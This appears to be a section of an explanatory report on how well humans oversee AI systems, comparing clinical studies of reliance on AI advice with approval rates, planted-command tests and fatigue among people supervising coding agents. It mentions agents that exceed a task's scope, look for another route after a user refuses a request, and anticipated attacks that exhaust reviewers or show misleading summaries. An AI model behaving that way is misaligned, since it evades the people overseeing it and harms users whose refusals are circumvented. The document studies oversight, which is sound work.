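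Expertise seems to protect people when it gives them an independent way to check. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in *Nature Medicine* of nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, who used an AI tool for skin conditions that explained its reasoning in plain language. The explanations persuaded people even when the diagnosis was wrong, and users can come away with "an unearned sense of expertise", according to the article. The effect was much weaker among people with clinical training, but it did not disappear.

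Medical training made no such difference in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, where physicians followed the false labels much as internet users had in the team's earlier study. One likely reason is that the disease and the drug were invented, so the physicians could not use their training to recognize the wrong labels. The skin study used a very different task, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it implies that doctors who supervise an AI with knowledge far beyond theirs could behave more like the public in the skin study than like the physicians in it.

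The clinical studies suggest that overseers' stated confidence and approval rates are poor substitutes for knowing whether an AI's answers are right. The physicians rated the AI above the middle of the reliability scale even when its labels contained no information, so high confidence would not be reassuring. A company that can't establish whether an answer is right may still be tempted to use these measures, because neither requires knowing the correct answer.

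Researchers may be able to score reliance even when overseers don't know the right answer, by using questions whose answers are known from another source. A biopsy can show whether a skin lesion is malignant even if no dermatologist can tell from the image, and a software test can reveal a bug that programmers miss when they read the code. Researchers could measure d′ on progressively harder cases. If it falls toward zero as the AI's advantage over the overseers grows, their approval on the hardest cases is weak evidence that the AI is right.

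A test of oversight also has to include errors that the overseers cannot detect. Missing them is not overreliance, but they are among the most important errors to count if an organization wants to know whether the AI's output is safe.

A more basic limit of planted errors is that whoever plants one must understand why it is wrong, so the test can contain only mistakes that people have some way to identify. A perfect score would be little evidence that reviewers could catch mistakes nobody has yet learned to recognize.

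### How often people approve agents' actions

Many programming agents ask permission before they run a command, which produces a large amount of data on human approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97 percent of these requests but reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts work. Anthropic interprets the high approval rate as a sign that many users click through without reading.

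The 97 percent approval rate has the same weakness as an override rate. It would hardly change if all users became perfect at spotting danger. Suppose 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous and users reject 3 percent of the safe ones. Their approval rate is 97.0 percent if they catch 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands and 96.9 percent if they catch all of them. The many rejected plans don't prove closer attention either, since a user may reject a harmless plan because it is not what they wanted.

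Anthropic also ran a test with planted errors, which is much better evidence. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. They rejected the dangerous command in 143 sessions, or 13.6 percent, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points.

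About 17 percent of testers caught the command early in a session, and about 5 percent caught it after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is a plausible explanation, though people with long sessions may have differed from those with short ones. Anthropic's article does not give the share of safe commands that were rejected, so readers cannot tell whether testers became worse at spotting danger or more willing to approve any command.

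Anthropic published these figures to support its decision to replace most permission requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and people might look more carefully at a command that could delete their own files. Still, even if real users caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate, they would approve more than half of them.

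Other studies suggest why approval is so common. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found 31 cases, among 290 reported incidents with agents, in which the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run. Even a careful reader may have no basis for rejecting such a request. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that people may approve repeatedly from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish, so repeated approval is not good evidence of growing trust.

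People also approve actions that go beyond the task they set. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), one group of participants wrote rules in advance for what an agent could do freely, what it had to ask about and what it could never do. They deferred most decisions, as 114 of their 140 rules required the agent to ask. Agents in this group took 148 actions that exceeded the task, 133 of them with the user's approval.

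Those numbers show that the person was usually present when this control failed. They do not amount to an approval rate of 90 percent, because they leave out the actions that users refused. The study also found that participants with rules saw fewer requests for such actions than people using the other designs but approved a larger share of them, so fewer interruptions did not make them more careful.

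Approval rates may not capture supervision that happens outside approval requests. The Decoder, reporting on an Anthropic study, says that new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and that this share rises with experience. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, though The Decoder describes the increase as small. These users may have switched from reading individual requests to watching the whole task. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) similarly hypothesizes that developers who watch an agent and step in when needed review its requests less closely. A test of this hypothesis would need to include both dangerous commands in the requests and errors that appear during the work.

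### How far the clinical results carry over

There are good reasons not to apply clinical results directly to people who oversee agents. Clinicians have years of training, can lose a lawsuit or a license over a mistake, and usually receive advice about one patient at a time. Someone who oversees an agent may have to follow hundreds of steps in an area they know only slightly. Physicians in the intensive care simulation would have stopped 83 percent of unsafe doses, while testers caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. This gap is little evidence of a general difference between doctors and programmers, because the physicians had just chosen their own dose and had six patients to consider.

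Long tasks also make it harder to set the overseer's threshold for flagging an output. A reviewer who flags 5 percent of right outputs causes little trouble when judging one recommendation. If the same reviewer checks every step of a flawless 50-step task, with the same chance of flagging each step, the probability of at least one needless stop is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92 percent. Few people would keep using an agent that was stopped so often. If the reviewer flagged only 1 percent of right steps, 39 percent of flawless tasks would still be stopped, and with the same d′ of 1.9 the reviewer would catch about a third of the wrong steps instead of 60 percent.

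Some failures don't appear in any single step. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes agents that stay within their permissions but exceed the scope of the task, and notes that agents often look for another route after a user refuses a request. A doctor who rejects a recommended drug normally doesn't have to worry that the software will try to give it another way. A test of agents therefore has to follow the task to its end and check whether the harmful result occurred, even if the overseer rejected one command along the way.

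Overseers of agents may also face deliberate deception. The Singapore Consensus cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers out with requests or to show them harmless-looking summaries. The errors in the clinical studies were sometimes persuasive, but nobody had designed them to exploit a tired reviewer. Results from those studies could therefore overestimate how well people would oversee an agent that reads hostile web pages.

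Other differences favor the people who oversee agents. A programmer can run a test or try a command on a copy of the files, and *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests that agents could save checkpoints so that developers can undo unwanted effects. A doctor cannot take back a drug once it is in the patient's blood. When actions are reversible, an overseer can miss an error at first and still prevent most of the harm, so a low catch rate at approval matters less. This does not apply when an agent sends emails or deletes the only copy of a database, because those actions cannot be undone.

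Because of these differences, clinical percentages are a poor forecast for other kinds of oversight and could be too high or too low. The methods carry over better, because an agent's overseer also has to notice an error, recognize it and stop it. Software companies can run some of the tests more easily than hospitals can. Anthropic could show a dangerous command to more than a thousand people without ever running it, while a hospital that planted a wrong dose on a ward would have to make sure no nurse gave it.
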